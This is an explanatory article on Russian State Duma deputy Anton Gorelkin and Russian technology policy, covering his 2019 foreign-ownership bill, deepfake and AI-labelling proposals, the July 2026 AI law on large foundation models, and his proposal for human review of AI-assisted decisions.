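# Anton Gorelkin on AI regulation and technology policy in Russia

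## Who Anton Gorelkin is and what his office lets him do

Anton Gorelkin is a Russian politician from the ruling party, United Russia. He represents part of Kemerovo Oblast, a coal-mining region in Siberia, in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. He is also first deputy chair of the Duma's committee on information policy, information technology and communications (the information policy committee). He first drew wide attention in 2019 with a bill on who may own Russian internet companies. More recently he has commented on deepfakes, labels for AI content, foreign and Russian AI models, and the law Russia adopted in July 2026 to support AI development (the 2026 AI law).

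A deepfake is an AI-made video, recording or image that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Labelling means marking material to show whether AI made it, either with a caption on the screen for viewers or with a hidden mark in the file for software. A large foundation model is an AI model, the kind behind a chatbot, that developers train on a very large body of data and put to many different uses. Engineers measure its size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 2026 AI law covers models with at least one billion parameters.

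### Career and posts

Gorelkin reported from Kemerovo for the state news agency TASS in the early 2000s, joined the regional administration in 2011 and served there as deputy governor, according to Wikipedia's article *Anton Gorelkin*. He entered the Duma in 2016 on United Russia's party list. In 2021 he ran instead in a single-member constituency covering the north of the region and half of its capital, and won 66% of the vote. He held the seat in the election of 18–20 September 2026 with 69%, while the runner-up, from the Liberal Democratic Party, had 8%. Since July 2023 he has also chaired the board of ROCIT, the oldest public organisation of the Russian internet.

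Committee posts lapse with each Duma, so for a few weeks that autumn he was only a deputy and committee member. On 3 September, a report for state television's news site, *Горелкин рассказал о соперничестве ИИ-моделей на уровне культурного кода* (Aleshin, 2026), still introduced him as first deputy chair. By 7 October, *Депутат Горелкин* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, called him just a member of the committee. The new Duma reappointed him first deputy chair on 13 October, according to Vedomosti's *Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике* (2026).

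Many deputies hold the same title. On the same day, the Duma appointed 80 first deputy chairs and 85 ordinary deputy chairs, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Госдума завершила работу по формированию своих комитетов* (2026). The international affairs committee got six first deputies and the security committee five. United Russia took 134 of the posts and the opposition 30, according to Kommersant's *Госдума утвердила кандидатуры заместителей председателей комитетов и комиссий* (2026).

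Gorelkin's committee had more than one first deputy chair in the last Duma. Another of them, Alexander Yushchenko, said in June 2026 that AI legislation should be "reasonable, not prohibitive" and promised round tables with the industry, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva's *В Госдуме выступили против «запретительной» законодательной базы в сфере ИИ* (2026). The chair was Sergei Boyarsky, who, like Gorelkin, belongs to United Russia and who succeeded Alexander Khinshtein in December 2024. The new Duma elected Boyarsky chair again on 30 September, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Госдума выбрала председателей комитетов девятого созыва* (2026). Gorelkin's opinions on AI are therefore those of one senior member, and they represent the committee's position only if the committee has voted for them.

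His formal authority over AI policy may also be shrinking. At that first sitting the Duma created a separate committee on digital development and AI, chaired by Alexander Sidyakin of United Russia. Meduza's *В Госдуме появится комитет по ИИ* (2026) had reported a forecast that it would cover online marketplaces, drones, AI and the creative industries. In mid-October the committee's remit was still in draft, but two of its members were already talking about amending the 2026 AI law, one of them to address copyright. ComNews, the trade outlet that interviewed them, described Boyarsky and Gorelkin's committee as traditionally dealing with communications and media regulation in *Госдума учредила комитет по цифровому развитию и ИИ* (2026). If the next AI bill goes to Sidyakin's committee, Gorelkin will have to work on it from outside that committee.

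### How a bill passes

Any deputy can introduce a bill alone, and so can the president, the government, a senator or a regional parliament. The Duma then assigns the bill to a lead committee, which gathers comments and recommends in writing that the chamber adopt or reject it. At the first reading, deputies vote on the general idea. The lead committee then sorts proposed amendments into those it recommends and those it does not. At the second reading, the chamber votes on the amendments and settles the wording, and at the third it votes on the finished text. A federal law needs 226 votes, a majority of all 450 seats. If the bill passes, it goes to the upper house, the Federation Council, and then to the president, who signs it or sends it back.

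A committee's recommendation isn't binding, so the chamber can pass a bill the committee opposed or reject one it backed. The committee's influence comes from controlling how bills are prepared, above all between the first and second readings, when a text can change completely. When a deputy prime minister attacked Gorelkin's ownership bill in July 2019, Gorelkin replied, "That's why the second reading exists, to rewrite it completely" (Interfax, *Sponsor of draft bill on significant IT companies ready to redraft it*).

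The time available for rewriting a bill varies a good deal. On 6 July 2026 Boyarsky told reporters that deputies would try to deal with the government's AI bill before the session ended, depending on the outcome of a sitting the next day (*Депутат Боярский*, 2026, in parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta). The bill was law by the end of the month, so the remaining readings, the upper house's approval and the president's signature together took about three weeks.

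Committees also vote on spending. On 16 November 2026 the information policy committee backed the digital ministry's amendments to the 2027–2029 budget, which included 7.5 billion roubles for the government's cloud platform and 4.9 billion for its public services portal. Boyarsky said the changes would add 5.17 billion roubles to the federal AI project in 2027. The committee approved only the amendments, although ComNews' headline, *ИТ-комитет одобрил увеличение расходов* (2026), described it as approving higher spending. The budget itself still needed the chamber's approval.

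### Internet bills before AI

The bill that first brought Gorelkin wide attention reached the Duma on 26 July 2019. It created a category of "significant information resources", which could be websites, information systems or programs. According to *Significant Informational Resources* (2019), a summary by the law firm Debevoise for its clients, the bill barred foreigners from owning such a resource directly and capped their direct or indirect stake in a company that owned one at 20% of the voting shares.

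The definition could cover any service that let its owner collect information about users in Russia, and a government commission would choose which ones qualified. A company over the limit would lose the right to advertise in Russia, which EWDN's *A new blow to investors' confidence* called an implicit way of cutting off its main income. The rules were to apply from 1 January 2020.

The bill's most likely targets were Yandex, the country's leading search company, and Mail.ru, and both objected immediately. Yandex said the bill "could destroy the unique ecosystem of Internet businesses" in Russia, where local firms competed successfully with global ones. Its shares fell more than 3% on the first trading day after the bill appeared. The communications minister, Konstantin Noskov, sided with the companies and called them "our national treasure", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Shares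 Drop on Draft Foreign Ownership Law* (2019).

Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov called the draft "destructive". A day later Gorelkin agreed to rework it with the companies (The Moscow Times, *Russia to Rework Draft Law on Limiting Foreign Ownership*, 2019). In August he denied wanting to nationalize Yandex (The Moscow Times, *Russian Lawmaker Says Draft Foreign Ownership Law Not Aimed at Nationalizing Yandex*, 2019).

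Outside the industry, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) described the bill as one of a series of regulatory attacks on internet businesses that followed that year's "sovereign internet" law, which had widened the state's control over the web. It predicted that Yandex would be the first victim and that ordinary citizens, whose freedoms were shrinking, would be the main losers in the long run.

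At a Duma discussion in October, the antimonopoly service and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, supported the idea but asked for changes, while the communications ministry refused to support it. Yandex's representative, Elena Bunina, argued that the mechanism would make it harder to raise capital abroad. According to a parliamentary source cited in Interfax's *Govt recommends restricting foreign participation in significant Internet resources*, the government then offered to back the bill if the cap rose from 20% to 50% minus one share and the criteria for a "significant" resource became more objective. This much milder limit would have kept foreigners from holding a majority of the votes without reducing them to a small minority.

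The bill never reached that stage. On 18 November 2019 Yandex announced a new governance structure. *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns* (Cordell, 2019) described it as a direct response to the company's disagreements with the government. A new Public Interest Foundation would take over Yandex's "golden share", which carries veto rights. The foundation could stop any single holder from building a stake above 10%, block deals over intellectual property or the transfer of Russian users' data, and appoint two of the company's eleven directors. Gorelkin called the plan a "win-win" and said he would withdraw his bill for revision. He insisted that the bill had never been about Yandex, that its purpose was Russia's "digital sovereignty", and that it would pass once he had finished it.

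It is hard to say how much of this was Gorelkin's doing. His bill failed, yet within four months Yandex, its most obvious target, had accepted controls that met some of the same concerns. However, Yandex had been discussing a new structure for more than a year, so the talks began before the bill. Investors also seem to have worried more about the Kremlin than about one deputy. Yandex's share price fell about 3% because of the draft, but it fell by a fifth in a single day in October because of rumours that the Kremlin supported a limit on foreign ownership.

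In December 2020 he again proposed a 20% limit on foreign ownership, this time in a draft covering online video services, and Yandex again warned against it. He also supported a law, signed by Vladimir Putin on 1 July 2021, that sought to bring foreign internet companies under Russian jurisdiction by requiring those with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open an office there. Unlike his earlier bills, which dealt with foreign ownership of Russian services, this law applied to foreign services and did not restrict who owned them.

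### From a channel post to a headline

Gorelkin publishes many of his views himself, and reporters use his posts as a source. In 2019 he announced on Facebook that his ownership bill was being withdrawn. By early 2025 he was using a Telegram channel. *Deputy Gorelkin* (2025), from the games industry outlet WN Hub, drew on that channel to report his reply to critics of a video game bill he had co-written. He said he had received "quite a lot" of letters and that some of the proposals deserved attention. In 2026 he was also posting on Max, a Russian messenger.

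On the afternoon of 7 October 2026, the state agency RIA Novosti published remarks by Gorelkin under the tag of a technology forum. In *Депутат ГД назвал анонимность одной из фундаментальных проблем интернета* (2026), he called anonymity one of the fundamental problems of the internet and said that reducing it is becoming a way to make the online environment healthier. That evening he wrote on Max that the Duma was not considering any initiative to ban social media for children or to check the age of internet users. He called such measures excessive, since parents should supervise a child's digital life and the state should give them the tools. He may have written the post to keep people from reading his earlier remarks as support for compulsory identification, though he did not say so.

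Several outlets ran the post within hours. Kazakov's *Госдума не рассматривает запрет соцсетей для подростков, заявил Горелкин* (2026), on state television's site, attributed it to Gorelkin's Max channel and noted that the digital ministry had also said it planned no such restrictions. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Депутат Горелкин* (2026) specified that the Duma was not considering these measures "at present". Kommersant's headline, *Горелкин исключил введение в России запрета на соцсети для детей* (2026), went further and said he had ruled out a ban in Russia.

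No deputy can do that. He had described the Duma's agenda on one evening and added his own opinion, and the government or any other deputy could have introduced a ban the next morning. His remarks on AI need the same care, because a headline that begins "the State Duma" may rest on a few lines Gorelkin posted on his own channel.

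## Deepfakes and labels on AI content

In September 2024 Gorelkin said he wanted a law to define deepfakes and hoped deputies would present the bill that autumn. He also said it was necessary to consider a complete ban on AI in election campaigning. He reported that the interior ministry was drafting amendments to the Criminal Code to make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance, which would let courts punish existing crimes more severely, and said election law could include something similar. *Russian MPs to tackle deepfakes* (2024), from the state broadcaster RT, took these remarks from Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

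Gorelkin said that "the best legal minds" were working on the definition. More than a year later, Russian law still defined neither "deepfake" nor "artificial intelligence", according to Realnoe Vremya's *AI content labelling*. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported that the 2026 AI law did define AI. But less than two weeks before Vladimir Putin signed that law, the government opposed a bill on deepfakes in criminal law, citing the continued lack of any sectoral law regulating them, so the missing definition held up the criminal plan too.

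### AI-generated people in election campaigns

The Duma passed a law on AI in campaigning in April 2026, and Putin signed it on 2 May. Campaign material may use an AI-generated image or voice only if it is that of an adult Russian citizen who has consented in writing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026). The news site www1.ru reported that the ban on use without consent covers real, fictional and dead people. Fictional and dead people cannot give written consent, so campaigns presumably cannot use their likenesses or voices.

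The law makes an exception for candidates, who may use AI versions of themselves, and for parties, which may use the images and voices of their own candidates. Gorelkin was running for re-election that September, so he could have used an AI version of himself in his campaign.

The rules are much narrower than the complete ban he had wanted parliament to consider. They concern people's faces and voices, so a party can still have a chatbot write its leaflets. They cover the most obvious abuse, a fake video of an opponent, because the opponent would not consent. Enforcing the consent rule is harder, because the authorities must first recognise a fake and find out who made it. Ella Pamfilova, the head of the Central Election Commission, had called AI in campaigning a "growing challenge" because deepfakes are increasingly difficult to tell from real recordings.

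### Deepfakes in criminal law

*Prospects of Legal Regulation and Algorithm for Marking Generative Content* (Bodrov and Lebedeva, 2024) cites a Hong Kong fraud in which criminals used a synthesized face and voice to steal 25 million dollars. In Russia, prosecutors could have charged them with fraud under the existing code. The legal scholar Leonid Golovko thinks that is enough, because fraud remains fraud whether the criminal deceives the victim in person, by telephone or with a fake video.

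Lawmakers who disagree have several options:

- **A new crime.** Making the fake would itself be an offence, even if the company never sent any money.
- **A qualifying feature.** The article on fraud would gain a clause on deepfakes with its own, heavier range of sentences. Other crimes would be unaffected unless parliament amended their articles too.
- **An aggravating circumstance.** Parliament would add deepfakes to the general list in Article 63 of the Criminal Code. A judge could then give a harsher sentence for any crime committed with one, but only within the range that the crime already carries.

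The executive whose face the criminals copied could bring a civil claim against them for using it without permission and ask for compensation. Nobody would go to prison as a result, and the executive would first have to find out whom to sue. Russian law doesn't directly ban deepfakes, but the Civil Code limits their use, according to the lawyer Boris Gerasin in RT's *Юрист Герасин рассказал, по каким признакам можно распознать дипфейк* (2026).

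Few of the arguments for a new crime deal with harmless uses of the technology. Alikhadzhiyeva (2025), in *Prospects for establishing criminal liability for crimes involving the use of identity substitution technologies*, gives the example of an advertisement for Sber, Russia's largest bank, that recreated the late actor Leonid Kuravlyov with his heirs' consent. She also describes an objection from another lawyer, V. N. Sitnik, that courts would punish the same act twice. Someone who made pornography with a deepfake, for instance, would face one charge for the pornography and another for the deepfake.

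The bills that reached the Duma did not take this option. On 16 September 2024, a week after Gorelkin's remarks, the deputy Yaroslav Nilov and the senator Alexei Pushkov introduced bill 718538-8. It would have added a qualifying feature to several crimes, including theft, computer fraud and extortion, for cases where the criminal used someone's image, voice or biometric data, real or faked. Alikhadzhiyeva considered this the wrong method and recommended adding a single aggravating circumstance to Article 63 instead.

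Deputies from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDPR), led by Leonid Slutsky, proposed exactly that on 14 July 2026, together with the senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin. Their bill, 1288702-8, covers AI-generated video, audio and images that imitate things a person never said or did, as well as material showing a person who doesn't exist. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko replied that the government had already commented on similar proposals in July 2024 and August 2025 and had not changed its position, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026). The July 2024 opinion came seven weeks before Gorelkin described the interior ministry's plan, so the government already had objections to a similar one when he spoke.

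The government objects that courts would apply the new rule badly if criminal law used a term that no other branch of law regulated. The Supreme Court instead noted that there had been few criminal cases involving AI, and preferred to add deepfakes to the laws on particular crimes such as fraud, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026). Nilov and Pushkov had proposed something similar in 2024, and the court's recommendation suggests that their bill had not become law.

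On 12 August Vedomosti reported, in *В Госдуму внесли проект об ужесточении наказания за дипфейки* (2026), that a bill to toughen punishment for crimes committed with AI and deepfakes had reached the Duma. The news coverage of that bill and the LDPR's ends with their introduction. Gorelkin is not among the named sponsors of any of these criminal bills, and his 2024 remarks on aggravating circumstances described the ministry's work.

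### The bill on labels for AI video

Russian politicians were discussing labels for AI content before there were bills on them. In early 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin gave the digital ministry until 19 March to work out how to identify AI-generated content, according to www1.ru's *Tightening the Screws on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That May, Anton Nemkin, a member of Gorelkin's committee, said work on the concept of a labelling law was under way. He favoured watermarks that were unobtrusive but clear to any user.

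The most prominent supporter was the committee's chair, Sergei Boyarsky. In July 2025 he argued that a person has, at a minimum, "the right to know who wrote the text", whether a human or an AI. He said many news outlets were already producing material automatically, and readers did not always understand who the author was. He therefore wanted compulsory labels on texts, articles and images, and planned to have the committee discuss them, according to www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans*. His argument concerns honest publishers and does not depend on anyone using AI for fraud.

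Two bills followed on 14 November 2025. Bill 1069302-8 would have made labels compulsory for AI video, and bill 1069331-8 set the fines. The labelling bill applied to video created, altered or processed with AI, wholly or in part, so that it imitated real people, objects or events. The law firm KKMP stressed in a brief for clients that the bill covered no other kind of material.

The bill made the owner of the website or platform responsible for labeling. Viewers would have seen a notice such as "generated by AI" for as long as the video played, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law on Information, Information Technologies, and the Protection of Information*. The file would also have carried a hidden tag recording the use of AI, the date of the tag and the platform owner's identity. The tag had to survive copying and downloading.

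Companies that broke these rules would have paid 200,000 to 500,000 roubles, officials 100,000 to 200,000 and individuals 10,000 to 50,000. After two weeks, on 28 November, the Duma's committee on state building and legislation returned the bill on fines to its sponsors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Code of Administrative Offenses*. The bill lacked the government's written opinion, which is a formal requirement. The labelling bill stayed in the Duma without the penalties meant to enforce it.

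In April 2026 the information policy committee recommended that the Duma reject the labelling bill. Gorelkin explained that "we would have to label 90% of the entire internet" and that scammers would ignore the rule. Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026), which took the quotation from Interfax, reported that the committee also found the proposal excessive and difficult to implement. The Duma rejected the bill on 10 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Duma rejected Bill amending Law on Information*.

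The 90% figure is doubtful. In March, Gorelkin had said that AI produced more than half of the content on social platforms and that its share might grow to 90%. In April, he gave that forecast as the amount to label. Marina Kim, another first deputy chair of the committee, put the share of AI content online at up to 70% that August. The reports of their remarks include no measurement to support any of these numbers.

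Even a correct figure would not have applied to this bill, which did not cover text, still images or sound. The objection is stronger against Boyarsky's proposal or the March 2026 draft, the digital ministry's earlier and stricter text for a general AI law. Still, Gorelkin had some reason to worry about the bill's breadth. KKMP could not tell from its wording whether it covered video that had only been cleaned of noise or colour-corrected with AI. If it did, a great many ordinary videos would have needed labels, and viewers would soon have learned to ignore the labels.

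His point about scammers has support from specialists. In *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) found visible labels a poor safeguard, partly because bad actors can easily get around them. Alexander Tokarenko, a member of an association of information security managers, thinks labels could do harm. He argues that if only law-abiding people use them, the public may trust whatever has no label, and that a false sense of safety is worse than a false sense of danger. He thinks labels might work if developers built them into AI tools, according to Govorit Moskva's *Эксперт усомнился в эффективности обязательной маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026).

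But the bill put the whole duty to label on platforms, which would have had to find and label scammers' videos themselves. It therefore depended on whether platforms could recognise AI video reliably and at a reasonable cost. KKMP expected them to need automatic detection systems, new upload procedures and a review of everything already on their sites. Gorelkin had brought up the cost of such checks in March, which was a stronger argument against this bill than the one about scammers.

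Labels would also have done little against a fraud like the one in Hong Kong if the criminals used a private call, because there would have been no published video for a platform to label. That doesn't answer Boyarsky's point, though, because a label on an honest broadcaster's news clip still helps viewers who want to know whether the clip is real.

Ivan Nikanov of Innopolis University took a middle position, telling Realnoe Vremya that labels should apply selectively, to news, politics and images of real people, where authenticity matters most. This would avoid most of the 90%. The public seems to want broader labelling. In a survey by the recruitment service SuperJob, 56% of Russians supported a law on compulsory labels for AI-generated video, audio, images and text, and 15% opposed it.

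### Labelling human work instead

In March 2026, before the committee turned against the bill, Gorelkin suggested in an interview with TASS labelling what people make without AI instead of labelling AI content. He called such work a "farm product" that a person had created "by his intellect, by his hands", according to www1.ru. If AI came to produce 90% of posts, he argued, a label on each of them would be meaningless. He intended to ask his colleagues to reconsider so that they would not pass a rule they would soon have to cancel.

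If Gorelkin is right about the growth of AI content, his plan to label human work would need far fewer labels than a rule that AI content be labeled. It would also give honest authors a reason to take part, because the label might attract readers or buyers, while makers of AI content would get no such reward for labeling theirs.

The farm comparison would hold only if someone checked that labelled works were made without AI, and as www1.ru pointed out, it's unclear how anyone would do that. A photographer could keep the original files and a novelist the early drafts, but people can fake these too, and few would keep them for an ordinary post. Gorelkin's argument about scammers also counts against a voluntary label for human work. Scammers can evade compulsory AI labels by leaving them off, but with a voluntary human-made label they could add it falsely and make a fake more convincing.

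The scheme would also need a definition of "without AI". Andrei Svintsov, a deputy chair of the committee, said in August 2026 that an ordinary photo filter is already a primitive form of AI processing. He was arguing against compulsory AI labels, which he thought would end up on everything. His point is an equal problem for Gorelkin's idea, since by that standard very little could carry the human label. Svintsov nevertheless said that work on labelling human-made material was under way, according to Govorit Moskva's *Депутат ГД назвал бессмысленной идею маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026).

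Kim made a similar suggestion on 23 August, comparing content made without AI to vegetables grown without pesticides rather than to farm produce. She said only that it felt as if labels for such content would soon be necessary, as state television's site reported in *В ГД не исключили, что скоро придется маркировать контент, созданный без ИИ* (2026). By the end of that summer, three senior members of the committee had publicly supported the idea.

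Svintsov had changed his mind. In April 2025 he wanted Russia to begin regulating AI with compulsory labels, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). There is no comparable evidence about Gorelkin. In his September 2024 remarks, he discussed definitions, elections and criminal law but did not ask for labels.

### From a duty to an option

The March 2026 draft, as it stood when Gorelkin spoke to TASS, would have made labels compulsory for AI content on online platforms. He objected that social networks would have to spend heavily on automated programs to check the labels, which he called irrational.

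By early July the final version of the bill had dropped the duty and only required platforms to let users label AI content if they wished, the radio station Business FM reported in *Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной* (2026). Experts told the station that this might encourage the industry to regulate itself but would not solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud.

From 1 March 2027, the 2026 AI law requires platforms with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to let users label audio or visual material they made with AI. The 2021 law on foreign internet companies uses the same threshold. Platforms do not have to look for AI content themselves, according to Izvestia's *Кнопка для нейросети* (2026). The law was adopted without specific penalties, as the Association of European Businesses noted in *Russia adopted its first AI law*.

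This outcome meets Gorelkin's main objections, since nobody has to label 90% of the internet and platforms avoid the cost of checking. That doesn't show that he caused it, because the text came from the government and the accounts of the change don't credit him. The labelling rule also didn't adopt his alternative, since the option it created is for marking AI content. Boyarsky got little of what he had asked for in 2025. Readers will learn that AI made a picture only if the person who posted it chooses to say so, and the rule doesn't cover text.

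In August, within weeks of the optional rule, a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation drafted amendments that would instead oblige users to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chaired the Duma's committee on state building and legislation, led the group. The state would decide what the label looked like, but the draft did not yet set a punishment for omitting it, according to CNews's *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026). Gorelkin's point about scammers applies far better to this draft than to the video bill, because the draft places the duty on the person who makes the content.

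The argument was still going on in late November, when the Communist deputy Alexander Ivachev told Life.ru that labels on AI photos and videos should be compulsory (*«Реальное фото или генерация»*, 2026). The site illustrated the interview with a picture its editors had made with ChatGPT and labelled as AI-generated.

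## A general AI law and the right to a human decision

In early 2026 the government was preparing a general AI law. The law that emerged in July, of which the optional labels are a small part, covers only large foundation models and does little for someone whose loan application a program has turned down. On 19 October 2026 Gorelkin proposed a right to have a person review such decisions, which would fill part of that gap.

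### One law or many

A general AI law sets common definitions, duties and rights for every field. Parliament could instead regulate AI in each field separately, by amending the laws on medicine, credit, elections and so on.

The best argument for a general law is that separate rules need common terms. The government opposed making deepfakes an aggravating circumstance because no other branch of law regulated them. On 9 June 2026, Anton Nemkin, then a member of Gorelkin's committee, argued more broadly that the lack of legal definitions hampered all work on AI, from fighting abuse to designing state support, according to ПРАЙМ's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ могут рассмотреть до конца 2026 года* (2026). A general law can also help people whose problem parliament didn't foresee. If a university's computer program rejects an applicant, a general law gives her the same rights as a bank's customer,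 even if nobody has written AI rules for universities.

The case for separate rules is that mistakes in different fields do different kinds of harm. A wrong diagnosis can kill, while a bank can reconsider a refused loan. A single law for every field will either be vague or burden a film recommendation service with precautions meant for hospitals. Russia's April 2026 law on election campaigning shows the advantage of a narrow rule. Written consent is a sensible condition for using someone's face in a campaign video, but it wouldn't help decide whether a program reads X-rays well enough.

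Parliament can also pass a single AI law whose strictness depends on the field. In February 2026 the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko described a framework law that would mainly restrict AI in healthcare, education, the courts and public safety. Businesses would face no new requirements for the time being, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026).

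### From a general draft to a law on large models

A draft with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI was already under discussion in Russia in April 2025. The March 2026 draft went further than Grigorenko's office had suggested. It appeared on 18 March and covered the development, deployment and use of AI systems, according to the law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026).

KKMP explained to clients that the draft divided responsibility among model developers, system operators, service owners and users, each with their own duties. One company could have several roles. A bank that connected its systems to another company's chatbot would be an operator, and if it let customers use the result, it would also be a service owner.

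Businesses objected. By May the government had dropped the restrictions on training data but kept a category of "trusted" models alongside the sovereign and national ones, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The presidential council on civil legislation also objected. Its experts found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Denuo. The government then removed the rules on trusted models, liability for AI and who holds copyright in works made with it.

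Denuo attributes these cuts to the council's criticism. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке нейросетей* (2026), reported instead that the government had revised the bill to reflect proposals from business, and that its focus had moved from neural networks in general to large foundation models. Both accounts may be right, since liability and copyright are civil law, which is the council's subject, and businesses had the most to gain from a narrower scope.

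On 25 June the government introduced the bill and the Duma's governing council circulated it to deputies. Two weeks earlier, Nemkin had said he expected the Duma to start considering framework legislation by the end of the year. Instead, deputies passed the bill in all three readings within two days, as CNews reported in *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026).

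According to the Duma's announcement, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), the vote on 8 July was on the second and third readings, so the first must have taken place on 7 July. That left about a day to rewrite the text between the first and second readings. The important changes had come earlier, while the government still controlled the draft. The Federation Council approved the law on 17 July, and the official portal published it with Putin's signature on 26 July, according to state television's site.

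### What the law covers and what it leaves out

The law defines AI broadly, as a set of technologies that imitate human cognitive functions and match or exceed the results of human intellectual work. But its rules apply only to large foundation models. To count as one, a program must:

- perform intellectual tasks at or above a human level;
- learn from data in order to find patterns, provide information, make decisions or predict results;
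- serve as a basis for other software;
- have at least one billion parameters;
- handle a large number of different tasks.

The lawyer Stanislav Rumyantsev, who set out these conditions in *Один ум хорошо, а два лучше* (2026), gives the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT as examples, along with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

According to Denuo, the law excludes narrow programs, including traditional machine learning, computer vision and website recommendation systems. A bank's credit-scoring program is usually of this kind. It may have far fewer than a billion parameters, and even a very large one would be excluded if it only scored borrowers. A model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because even a small program can wrongly stop someone's disability benefit.

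Developers of sovereign and national large models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation, but developers of other large models don't have to, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). Anyone who offers a large model to users in Russia must tell them who owns the rights to what they make with it.

The law also settles part of the copyright question by allowing developers of sovereign and national models to train them on protected works if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical restrictions. Denuo assumes they can do so without paying. Yet on 22 June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) listed training on protected data among the matters postponed to later acts, along with liability and the regulation of data centres. Either the government restored the provision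 at the last moment or the article was mistaken.

The government will decide much of the rest, including how to support developers, how to check models before giving them a special status and when organisations may use only models with that status. Other federal laws and presidential acts may set special rules for defence, policing, anti-money-laundering work and public administration, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the AI law a framework law and said deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year. In October the digital ministry was preparing six decrees to fill in the details, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Закон для нейросети* (2026).

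The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its rules on model statuses, developers' duties, labels and the use of protected works start on 1 March 2027, according to *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ для энтузиастов, обучающих ИИ на публичных данных* (2026), published on the software community site Linux.org.ru. Until then, the law consists mostly of definitions, principles and powers. Existing systems have a transition period until 1 September 2032.

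### Where Gorelkin stands

At each stage of this process, Gorelkin spoke mostly about particular problems: deepfakes and elections in September 2024, and labels in March and April 2026. He opposed compulsory labels both in the general draft and in a separate bill, so he evidently objected to the requirement itself.

His October proposal would create a single right covering employment, credit and welfare, which is closer to a general law. His positions as a whole fit a mixture of rights that apply across sectors and narrow rules. This is an inference from what he supported and opposed, since he did not say in any of these remarks whether he preferred a general law to sectoral ones.

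He has also complained about problems with AI that the 2026 law does not address. On 25 September he wrote on Max that AI was potentially threatening the cognitive abilities of new generations and causing "literally a worsening of the quality of life". He said that companies' plans for data centres had created record demand for memory chips and made them more expensive, that manufacturers were giving up on budget phones, and that smartphones would become an unaffordable luxury in developing countries. He added that devices were getting worse because manufacturers were prioritising savings over new features, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Депутат Горелкин: Минусы искусственного интеллекта становятся все ощутимее* (2026).

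The newspaper's account of the post includes no research on young people's thinking, and Gorelkin himself called that threat only potential. His claim about memory is plausible, because a few companies, chiefly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, supply memory for both servers and phones. If data centres buy much more of it, phone makers will probably have to pay more too. Phone prices are therefore likely to rise, but cheap phones may not be gone for good, because memory prices have risen and fallen many times and manufacturers can build more factories.

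This post is in some tension with the law, which aims to speed up the development of large models in Russia. More models would mean more data centres and more demand for memory, although Russia is a small part of the world market.

### A refused loan

Gorelkin's proposal of 19 October covers decisions made with the help of AI. He said safeguards were especially important for dismissals, loan applications and benefits, according to RT's *Депутат Горелкин предложил защитить россиян от решений, принятых ИИ* (2026), which took his remarks from the news site Gazeta.Ru.

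Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan. The bank would have to warn her in advance that an algorithm would help assess her. If the algorithm predicts that she won't repay and the bank refuses the loan, she could ask for a review, which the bank would have to complete within 30 days. A specialist would examine her case and write a short justification for the decision. Gorelkin would ban reviews in which the specialist simply agrees with the algorithm.

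Without the warning, she might not know that she had anything to appeal, though it would not improve her chances. A thirty-day wait is probably acceptable for a car, but the seller of a flat might have found someone else by then, and a person wrongly refused a benefit could go a month without money.

Russia already has a similar protection. Article 16 of its personal data law forbids decisions that affect people's rights if they rest solely on automated processing, unless the person consents in writing or a federal law allows it. The organisation must explain how it makes such decisions and answer an objection within 30 days, the same period Gorelkin suggests. The word "solely" weakens the protection, because the bank can argue that a human made the decision if an employee clicks a button to confirm each refusal. The most useful part of Gorelkin's proposal is its ban on merely agreeing with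 the program, which would close that loophole.

It would also be the hardest part to enforce. A specialist may study the woman's file for an hour or for ten seconds before agreeing with the program, and she receives the same refusal either way. Specialists also have a reason to agree. If one of them approves the loan and the woman stops paying, the bank will want to know why he overruled the program, but it will probably never find out if he confirms a mistaken refusal.

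The written justification would help because it would give her something to check. If the specialist writes that her income is too low and lists it as half of what she earns, she can see the mistake. But he could write "insufficient creditworthiness" every time, or have a chatbot write a longer justification.

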